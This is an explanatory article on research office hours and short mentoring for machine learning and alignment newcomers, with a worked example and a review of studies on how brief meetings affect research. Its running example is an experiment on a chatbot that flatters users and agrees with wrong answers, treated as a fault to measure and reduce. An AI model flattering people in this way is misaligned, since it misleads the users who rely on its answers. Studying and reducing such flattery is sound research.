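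By his own account in *ML Office Hours, v.2.0*, Jang has mentored about 100 people, helping some get their first job offers in machine learning and many learn to focus on important research questions. He doesn't say how many of the 100 finished a project. He has broadened the service since leaving Google. According to Esra'a Saleh's list *Researchers with Open Offices*, he now accepts people from all backgrounds and gives feedback on research and engineering as well as career advice.

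A newer offer, *AI Office Hours* (2025), comes from a blogger called Shagun, who began with four 15-minute slots a month in August 2025. After an enthusiastic response, Shagun raised the number to six in January 2026. Slots go to whoever fills in the form first. Shagun will discuss early research ideas, side projects and questions about training large models, but won't debug code, read a full paper or supervise a project. The engineer who retrained a chatbot to flatter its users less could therefore ask whether her experiment needs another comparison, but couldn't ask for comments on a ten-page draft.

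ML Collective, a nonprofit run by volunteers, lists eight researchers and their preferred topics on its *Machine Learning Office Hours* page. The topics include reinforcement learning, language processing and information theory, and visitors book directly with the researcher they want. Six of the eight also offer to talk about careers or graduate school. The organisers remind visitors that hosts give up part of their day for them, and ask anyone who can't come to cancel.

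ML Collective also invites junior researchers who are working on a project "in a vacuum" to give a short presentation at one of its research jams. This could suit the engineer better than a call if she doesn't know what kind of specialist she needs, because several people would hear about her experiment.

Saleh's list includes 22 individuals and four mentoring programmes or further lists. Many of the individuals set aside an hour or two a week, often with students from under-represented groups in mind. None of the 22 names alignment as a topic. Alan Chan probably comes closest, offering to discuss how AI might affect someone's field. A machine learning researcher can still find many of the faults in an alignment experiment, because mistakes such as a missing comparison are the same in any subfield. But the engineer would need someone else to tell her whether reducing flattery in today's chatbots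 is likely to matter for more capable systems.

### Offers aimed at alignment researchers

Gurkenglas is the only adviser in AISafety.com's directory who explicitly offers advice on alignment research, and began offering help in June 2021 with a post called *Would you like me to debug your math?* At AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting research in the field, Gurkenglas had watched participants write long loops where a single matrix multiplication would do. In the post, Gurkenglas offered to watch people work over a shared screen and look for mistakes in their mathematics or programs. People could think aloud, talk about theory or work as if nobody were watching.

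About 280 views of the post led to five meetings. To explain the low response, one satisfied user said they probably would not have got in touch if they had seen the post first, because approaching strangers is hard and their work might not have seemed worth someone else's time. They also would not have known what they were missing. When Gurkenglas repeated the invitation in January 2025 in *I'm offering free math consultations!*, a reader gave a simpler explanation, saying that the title had promised mathematics, the text was mostly about programming, and it was hard to tell whom the offer was for.

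Most people ask Gurkenglas to watch them code. The advice that has helped most of them is to use a debugger, which runs a program one step at a time and shows its values. Programmers are often wrong about what their program is doing, and someone who prints only one or two values can easily miss an unexpected one. Gurkenglas tells people whose mathematics involves no code to write some, or have an AI model write it, so they have data to check their ideas against.

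*Advisors*, the directory page, mentions "many positive reviews". Gurkenglas reports praise from almost every user, and specifies that this means four people. One was building a first large mobile app and expected to save hundreds of hours. Another barely discussed mathematics in a session of about two hours, but liked how quickly Gurkenglas understood unfamiliar code. These testimonials are mostly about programming. The best example of influence on alignment research, also reported by Gurkenglas, is a suggestion that led another researcher to develop a new concept in infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason about a world too complex for it to model fully.

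In *Book a Time to Chat about Interp Research* (2024), Logan Riggs offered something closer to ordinary research feedback. Riggs works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and specialises in sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Junior and senior researchers could ask Riggs to review a paper or code, suggest next steps or help them explain their results. Riggs was tired of coding but still happy to talk about research all day, and hoped to spend at least 20 hours doing so that December. The offer suited newcomers with an interpretability result, provided they saw the post that month.

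Public booking links don't always attract people. The host of *Solving interpretability week*, an earlier attempt to get people working together on alignment problems, posted one the first time but met only people the host had messaged individually. Newcomers may also do better by writing to a particular researcher with a specific question than by waiting for an open invitation.

Carson Jones offered alignment researchers help with how they work. Jones had spent four years in operations at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, and said this did not include research. In free conversations of up to an hour, Jones mainly asked questions to help people form their own plans for improvement. Researchers complained most often about motivation and procrastination. One who kept losing focus to interruptions rearranged their working environment to prevent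 them. Jones could be a good person to talk to for a researcher who has known for weeks which experiment to run and still hasn't started, but not for one who needs help designing it.

### Which offers are still open

| Host | Subject | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Gurkenglas | Mathematics, code and alignment research | Active in the directory in March 2026 |
| Riggs | Interpretability | Offer made for December 2024 |
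| Jones | Working habits of alignment researchers | None recent |
| Shagun | Machine learning | Slots added in January 2026 |
| ML Collective | Machine learning | Booking page online in January 2026 |
| Jang | Machine learning | Sign-up form online in January 2026 |

The last two entries are weaker evidence than the others because a booking page can stay online long after its owner stops checking it. Of the three hosts who have focused on alignment, only Gurkenglas was clearly still available in 2026. A newcomer could also try the advisers at the Moonshot Alignment Program.

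Other alignment groups help people meet researchers but don't offer bookable feedback. Softmax runs *Alignment Hours*, informal monthly gatherings for researchers and engineers at its San Francisco office, and held two in February 2026. In November 2025, the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop set up a public directory of interpretability researchers who were going to the NeurIPS conference and were happy for strangers to contact them. A newcomer could use such a directory to find someone in the right subfield, but would still have to persuade them to meet.

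Some events called office hours are career advising sessions, with little time to discuss anyone's experiments. At *AI Safety & Biosecurity Career Pivot Office Hours*, held at the San Francisco coworking space Mox, people can drop in to discuss changing careers and perhaps leave with an introduction. The organisers of the ICLR conference also used to call their mentoring sessions office hours. At the 2025 *Mentorship Hour*, attendees joined mentors at round tables for 45 minutes over lunch, and a bell rang about halfway through to prompt them to change table or topic. The suggested questions included how to choose a research area, when to change supervisor and whether to quit a PhD.

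### What a researcher needs to know

Suppose the engineer has fixed her first experiment and now wants to know what happens inside the original chatbot when it flatters someone. She finds a "direction", a pattern of activity across many of the network's units, that is stronger when the model is about to agree with a user who is wrong. When she subtracts that pattern while the model runs, the share of flattering answers on 200 questions falls from 60% to 38%. She believes she has found where the model represents flattery.

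A researcher with half an hour first needs to know exactly what the claim is. "I found the flattery direction" could mean that the direction predicts flattery, causes it, or affects nothing else, and each claim would need different evidence. A narrower claim is easier to judge, such as that subtracting this direction reduces flattery more than an equally large change in some other direction would.

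The researcher also has to see the evidence, including how many questions she used and what the answers looked like. A few striking examples aren't enough, because she may have picked them for being striking. Ten answers chosen at random would be more useful. If half of them are gibberish, she has damaged the model, and her scoring program has counted nonsense as honesty.

The details of the method also matter, such as which model she used, how she chose the direction, how strongly she subtracted it, and whether she found it using the same 200 questions she tested it on. If she used the same questions, the direction may work only on those. She might leave this out of a short summary because it seems like a technicality, but it could determine whether the result means anything.

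Finally, the researcher has to know the subfield. Someone who has done similar experiments will probably ask within minutes what happens when she subtracts a random direction, and may know who has already tried the idea. A specialist in robotics might need the whole meeting to get that far. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah writes that PhD students often pitch their projects to visiting researchers. He thinks this may not be very productive unless the two have similar interests, and suspects the students would learn more by asking how the visitor chooses problems. The engineer could ask the same question if the only host available works in another area.

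### What half an hour can catch

A researcher can spot some faults from a project's description. A specialist who has read a paper on the same question can point the engineer to it, which may save her a month or send her towards a part of the question that the paper left open. The researcher can also quickly spot a missing baseline, meaning a result to compare hers with. If subtracting a random direction lowers flattery to 40%, lowering it to 38% with her direction no longer shows that she has found anything special. She might also want to know whether the model "really wants" to please people. The researcher can ask what result would convince her that it doesn't, and if she can't think of one, she needs a different question.

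Other faults don't show up in a summary. A proof can be wrong in one line on page six, and a careful reader may need several hours to find it. The researcher might test the theorem on a small example, but if no error turns up in a half-hour chat, that may only be because nobody has read the proof yet. Similarly, if a bug makes the engineer's program subtract the direction from the wrong layer of the network, the plot can still look reasonable. Someone has to read the code or watch it run, as Gurkenglas does, and even then one session may not be enough.

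She can deal with some of this before the meeting. AI models can read all six pages, search for earlier papers, check a program for errors and suggest baselines. They may also raise several objections that don't matter. She can then ask the researcher which of the remaining objections to take seriously.

Research judgement takes longest to improve. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentors many newcomers, describes it in *My research process* as the intuitions and reasoning that guide open-ended decisions, such as which problem to choose or which odd result to follow up. People get better at it by finding out whether their decisions were right. They may learn within hours or days that an experiment was bad, but it can take months or years to learn that a problem was badly chosen, and few people get to choose many problems.

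Asking a mentor about a research idea is quicker than trying it. Nanda advises people to predict what their mentor will say before asking, and to look into the reasoning whenever the prediction is wrong. Olah suggests asking a mentor to rate a list of research ideas from 1 to 10, then discussing the ones they disagree on. He accepts that these ratings are less reliable than trying the ideas, but a researcher can collect far more ratings than results.

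Either exercise would fit into office hours. The engineer could write down ten ideas, rate them herself and compare her ratings with the researcher's in 20 minutes. She would learn a little from one session and probably much more from six, since she could see whether her predictions were improving. That is a good reason to prefer a host who takes repeat bookings. Jang designed his calls to be repeated, and Gurkenglas is generally happy to have several with the same person.

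### Preparing for the meeting

The table below compares two versions of a half-hour meeting about the direction the engineer found. In one she explains everything from scratch, and in the other she has sent one page beforehand. The numbers are illustrative.

| Use of the time | Explained from scratch | One-page brief |
|---|---|---|
| Introductions and the question | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Explaining or reading about the experiment | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
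| Clarifying details | 8 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Looking for ways the result could be wrong | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Choosing the next experiment | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Repeating the advice back | 0 minutes | 3 minutes |
| **Total** | **30 minutes** | **30 minutes** |

Without the page, she starts with how she became interested in flattery, describes her earlier experiment and explains which model she used. The researcher interrupts to ask what counts as a flattering answer. They reach the result after 16 minutes and spend another eight sorting out the details. The researcher then says she should compare it with a random direction. She writes this down, but they have no time to discuss how large the random change should be or how many random directions to try.

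The brief starts with her claim, "Subtracting this direction makes the model flatter people less often." The next four or five lines describe the model, the questions and how she found the direction. One plot shows the share of flattering answers as she subtracts more of the direction, with a second line for the share of all answers that make sense. She says she has already checked the direction on new questions. She ends the page with a question, "What else could explain the drop?"

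The researcher can now begin with the plot. If the two lines fall together, the model is flattering people less partly because it is breaking down. They agree that she will try 20 random directions of the same size, count only answers that make sense, and test whether a plain instruction not to flatter works as well. When she repeats the plan back, the researcher corrects one mistake. She had planned to choose the best strength for her own direction but not for each random one.

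In this example, the time for finding problems and deciding how to address them rises from six minutes to 17. The difference matters even more in the 15-minute slots that Jang and Shagun chose. The engineer would run out of time before finishing her description if she explained from scratch, but with the page she would have about five minutes left for criticism. That is enough to discuss the random directions but probably not the rest of the plan.

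Hosts differ in how they like to prepare. In *Things that make me enjoy giving career advice*, Nanda writes that two hour-long calls without preparation feel like less effort to him than one that needs an hour of reading. He would rather open a document when the call starts and comment as he reads. The table allows three minutes for this reading. The engineer could send the page the day before, say that reading it early is optional, and have it open on her screen.

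Nanda's tips are mainly about career conversations, but several also apply to research. He likes people to say what they have already tried, so he doesn't suggest it, and to tell him when he is explaining something they know. He expects about 90% of a mentoring conversation to be of little use and the rest to be especially valuable, and the person asking often has a better idea of which part is which. If the researcher spends five minutes on the history of interpretability, the engineer should politely steer the conversation back to her plot.

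### Limits of the format

Hosts are unpaid. Jang hoped to meet new people and see more experiments run than he could run alone. Jones wanted practice at a kind of conversation that might one day become a paid job. These reasons can disappear when a host changes jobs or starts a new project, which helps explain why so many offers lapse. Hosts also have no obligation to help visitors after a meeting. Jang reserved the right to decline meetings he thought were a poor use of his time, and Shagun does not offer ongoing supervision, although a good conversation might lead to a separate arrangement. If the comparison with random directions gives a confusing result two weeks later, the engineer may have to find somebody else and explain everything again.

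Hosts may also give advice outside their expertise. A researcher who knows how to test a direction in a neural network may have strong opinions about which alignment problems matter most, and the engineer can't easily tell which advice rests on experience. She could ask how the researcher formed a view and whether others in the field share it. Nanda says he has no confident answers to questions such as which approach to alignment is most promising, though he is happy to give his impressions.

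Some researchers would tell beginners to ignore their mentors. Olah quotes the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who thinks most of his errors came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that everybody first called most of his best ideas useless or uninteresting. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because people who ignored good advice and got nowhere are much less likely to be asked for their views on research.

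The disagreement matters mostly for judgements about which ideas are worth pursuing. If the researcher tells the engineer that a random direction might work as well as hers, she can run the comparison to find out, so the researcher's eminence doesn't matter. A second opinion matters more if the researcher calls flattery a dull problem, because no quick experiment will settle that.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether office hours improve visitors' research. The public evidence consists of Jang's summary of his own mentoring, a few grateful comments about Gurkenglas, and Jones's report that a number of researchers found the conversations productive. ML Collective asks visitors for feedback, but satisfied visitors may still run the same flawed experiment. A host could learn more by writing down the main suggestion from each call and asking three months later whether the person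 had tried it and what happened. Nanda already likes to hear from people a few months after a call, and particularly values their estimate of how much difference it made, even when the answer is "probably not much".

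## Experiments on what brief meetings do for research

Nobody seems to have studied how office hours affect visitors' research. The closest evidence comes from medicine, political science and economics, where researchers have used random assignment, and in one case a hurricane, to study how meetings affect scientists' later work. Most of these studies counted joint projects or publications, which are much easier to measure than whether somebody fixed a flawed experiment.

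### A grant symposium at Harvard

In early 2012, Harvard Medical School offered up to $800,000 for research on new medical uses of imaging technologies such as MRI. Every application needed at least two people, at least one of whom had attended one of three evening symposia. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) used these evenings to test whether scientists miss potential collaborators because finding them takes too much effort.

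The 402 participants came from Harvard and its hospitals, and nearly three quarters were faculty members. The organisers randomly assigned each person to an evening they could attend and to one of that evening's four rooms, which held 28 to 43 people. Each participant had a poster about what they wanted to find out, why it mattered and what they needed to succeed. For 45 minutes, half the people stood by their posters while the rest walked around and talked to them, and then the two halves swapped for another 45 minutes. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so they could look up people they had not met.

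Of the 6,702 pairs who spent 90 minutes in the same room, 19 (0.28%) applied for a grant together. Of the 19,962 pairs who attended on the same evening but in different rooms, 33 (0.16%) did. Sharing a room therefore raised the chance of a joint application by about 75%, but this was only 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one extra joint application for every 850 pairs.

About 11 of the 19 pairs would probably have applied together anyway, so the sessions produced around eight new partnerships. Each participant shared a room with about 33 others, which gives the average gain per person:

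33 × 0.12 percentage points ≈ 4 percentage points

So about one participant in 25 gained a partner, though even this estimate is uncertain. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for the relative increase, which corresponds to a range from less than one extra pair to about 12. Whether the result is significant at the usual 5% level depends on the statistical model.

Only people who worked on the same kind of disease seem to have benefited. The pair counts below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages in the paper.

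| Pair's clinical areas | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Same area | 11 of 824 applied together (1.3%) | 9 of 2,375 (0.4%) |
| Different areas | 8 of 5,878 (0.14%) | 24 of 17,587 (0.14%) |

These counts are small, but the pattern makes sense. Two neurologists can be discussing the details of a project within minutes, while a neurologist and a dermatologist may spend that time explaining their fields to each other.

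The experiment can't show whether the conversations improved anyone's own research. Every participant had 45 minutes at their poster to discuss their idea with other scientists, so no group went without a chance of feedback. If the comments had improved all 402 ideas equally, the comparison between pairs would look the same. Reviewers scored the applications, and pairs who had shared a room did no better than other pairs, but both had the same opportunity for criticism.

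The setting was also unusually favourable to collaboration. The participants worked for the same group of institutions and could apply for funding that required a partner. An aspiring alignment researcher at a conference may have neither advantage.

### The same scientists six years later

Some participants wore electronic badges that recorded when two people faced each other at close range. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) combined the badge data for 306 scientists with their publications from 2013 to 2018. The resulting dataset had 15,817 pairs of scientists who had attended on the same evening.

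On average, sharing a room had no detectable effect on how many papers two scientists wrote together, how often they cited each other, or what Lane and colleagues call knowledge transfer. Librarians file medical papers under standard subject terms, and Lane and colleagues measured knowledge transfer by counting the terms that one scientist had used before the symposium and the other took up only afterwards.

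The result changed when the researchers sorted pairs by how many subject terms they had shared before the symposium. Among pairs that had shared between three and 11, a conversation of at least a minute raised the proportion of transferred terms from 4.1% to 7.7%. That is about six new terms per scientist, roughly as many as a single paper has. Pairs that had shared fewer or more terms gained little. A short conversation may therefore lead someone to take up a new topic, though using a new term doesn't show that their research improved.

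The results for joint papers are weaker. Lane and colleagues estimate that talking led to about 1.2 extra joint papers when two scientists' clinical areas partly overlapped (confidence interval −0.2 to 2.6), and to about one fewer when the areas were identical. But two scientists' areas could partly overlap only if at least one of their proposals covered two areas, and only about 4% of proposals did. The estimate of 1.2 papers therefore depends on about 13 people and those they could have met.

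The result also depends on a calculation that magnifies small differences. People choose whom to talk to, so comparing pairs who talked with pairs who didn't would be misleading. Lane and colleagues instead used the random room assignments, which raised the chance of a conversation by about 13 percentage points, and attributed the whole difference between rooms to those extra conversations. For partly overlapping pairs, sharing a room made a difference of only about 0.2 joint papers, which the calculation scaled up to 1.2. The same method predicts that two scientists in the same field who talked would later cite each other minus 2.2 times, which is impossible. Meeting a rival may well make people less keen to cite them, as Lane and colleagues suggest, but the size of the estimated effect is not believable.

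The follow-up seems to conflict with the first study, in which people from the same clinical area gained most. Lane and colleagues think that scientists facing a grant deadline turn to someone with a similar background, whereas over several years they do better with someone whose knowledge differs from their own. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for the long-term claim.

### A conference cancelled by a hurricane

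Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start on 30 August. The programme was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, could check whether the people who would have taken part later wrote papers together.

The researchers needed to know how much these people would have collaborated if the conference had gone ahead. Any change between earlier years and 2012 could have reflected a trend across political science, so they also used a second large conference for comparison. This was the Midwest Political Science Association's annual meeting, which has a similar format and took place in April, months before the storm. In a hypothetical case, if the share of participants who later collaborated had fallen from 17% to 14% at the cancelled conference and from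 15% to 14% at the Midwest one, the general trend would account for one point of the three-point fall and the cancellation for the other two.

The data covered 17,467 academics who appeared in the two conferences' programmes between 2009 and 2012. Campos and colleagues looked for working papers and journal articles that came out roughly one to four years after each meeting, excluding further work by people who had already presented a paper together there. They estimate that the cancellation cut a participant's chance of writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. By that estimate, a conference of several thousand people gives about one participant in 40 a collaboration they would not otherwise have had.

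Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reported the loss as 76 joint papers (624 expected, 548 actual), but in the original study the 76 are pairs of collaborators.

The losses were mainly among people from different institutions, who have fewer other chances to meet. Collaborations fell by about half among people working on the same broad theme, but did not fall detectably among people assigned to the same session. Collaborators may therefore have been meeting outside the formal sessions, which would fit the common advice to spend a conference in one-on-ones. This is only a guess, because the study doesn't record who talked to whom.

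The conference's cancellation had no detectable effect on how many papers its participants published in total. They seem to have found other co-authors or carried on with other projects. But when two of them published together, their paper appeared on average in a journal ranked about five places lower, out of roughly 150. Campos and colleagues think conferences help people find better-suited co-authors than they would among their usual contacts.

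Campos and colleagues also tested whether authors had benefited from discussing their paper face to face at the conference. They compared papers with at least two authors due to attend and papers with only one, and found that the cancellation had no detectable effect on either group's chances of publication. This is the study's closest test of feedback, since presenters would also have missed comments from a discussant and an audience. But only 206 of the 4,738 papers in this comparison appeared in the journals the researchers searched, so they could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit.

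An earlier study of the same cancellation, Leon and McQuillin's *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (2016), did find an effect on the papers themselves. It estimates that presenting a paper brings 15 to 17 extra downloads within two years and raises its chance of being cited by five percentage points. The most likely reason is that more people know the paper exists. Criticism may also have improved some papers, but downloads and citations don't distinguish between the two effects.

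Participants who had never published are probably the most similar to newcomers. The cancellation had only weak effects on their later publication, in no consistent direction. Most of them were still far better placed than someone working alone in the evenings, because they had already got onto the programme of a major conference.

### Mentoring and written feedback

Experiments on mentoring study people earlier in their careers. The American Economic Association runs a two-day workshop for women starting academic careers, and for years it assigned places at random. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics* reports that women who got a place were more likely to stay in academia than those who did not. Inside Higher Ed reports that they were also more likely to win tenure in selective departments, and that the researchers checked on both groups four to 14 years later.

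A second analysis, *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists*, found that the workshop led to three additional co-authors, 1.6 more publications and 43 more citations to those publications before tenure. Some of the gain in publications remained after adjusting for the extra co-authors, which the paper presents as evidence that the information at the workshop also helped. That inference is less secure than the main result because the workshop changed how many co-authors people had, so women with equal numbers of co-authors in the two groups may differ in other ways.

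This is good evidence that a short event can affect a research career for years. But two days is much longer than a half-hour call, and the participants already had academic posts. They also got advice, contacts and a group of peers at once, so the trial can't show how much any comments on their research contributed.

Studies of comments alone are rarer. In Times Higher Education's *Getting early feedback on research ‘boosts final destination’*, a researcher called Minondo describes a study of the papers that PhD students used to apply for academic jobs. Papers with 10% more comments and seminar presentations tended to appear in journals with a 4% higher impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited. Minondo thinks the comments improved the papers. But the comments weren't assigned at random, and a promising paper also attracts more invitations and more readers willing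 to comment.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, did assign feedback at random, though it came from an AI system. They took 31,020 papers posted online in the first half of 2024. For about half, they emailed the authors a link to comments on the paper, including a review, suggested titles and a grammar check. The other authors were not emailed. Over the next month, the feedback increased the number of revised versions by 12.55%. As at Harvard, the absolute change was small, at one extra revision for every 200 papers.

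The increase was about 19% among early-career authors and too small to distinguish from zero among more experienced ones. This fits the idea that feedback matters most to people who get little of it, but a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in the other doesn't establish that the effect differs between them.

A revision is at least a response to feedback, so this experiment is more relevant to research advice than a count of co-authors, but it doesn't show that the papers improved. Wang and colleagues found signs of more changes to papers' substance, but only in an exploratory analysis, and some authors may have revised simply because an email reminded them of the paper. The figure could also understate what feedback can do, because it includes people who never opened the link, and the comments came from 2024 models and arrived one to five months after the authors had posted a complete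 draft. The engineer would find it much easier to add a comparison with random directions while her experiment was still running.

The economists Danila Serra and Elira Kuka designed a trial that is closer to office hours. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, junior economists receive either feedback on a research paper from a volunteer senior scholar or no feedback. This separates the effect of the scholar's comments from the other benefits of a workshop, although a full paper gives a reviewer much more to work with than a half-hour conversation does. In another trial, listed in the AEA RCT Registry as *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, PhD students and junior economists are due to receive either a general-purpose AI system or one built to give structured research feedback. The trial is due to run until June 2028. Because both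 groups get AI help, it won't measure what a human adviser adds.

An alignment researcher who gets more requests for calls than they can accept could run a small version of Serra and Kuka's trial. Applicants would each send a one-page description of their experiment, and the researcher would draw lots to decide who gets a call. Two months later, all applicants would send an updated page, and specialists who didn't know who had received a call would judge whether each applicant's evidence supported their claim. With 20 people in each group, only a large effect would be clear, but several researchers could use the same form and combine their results.
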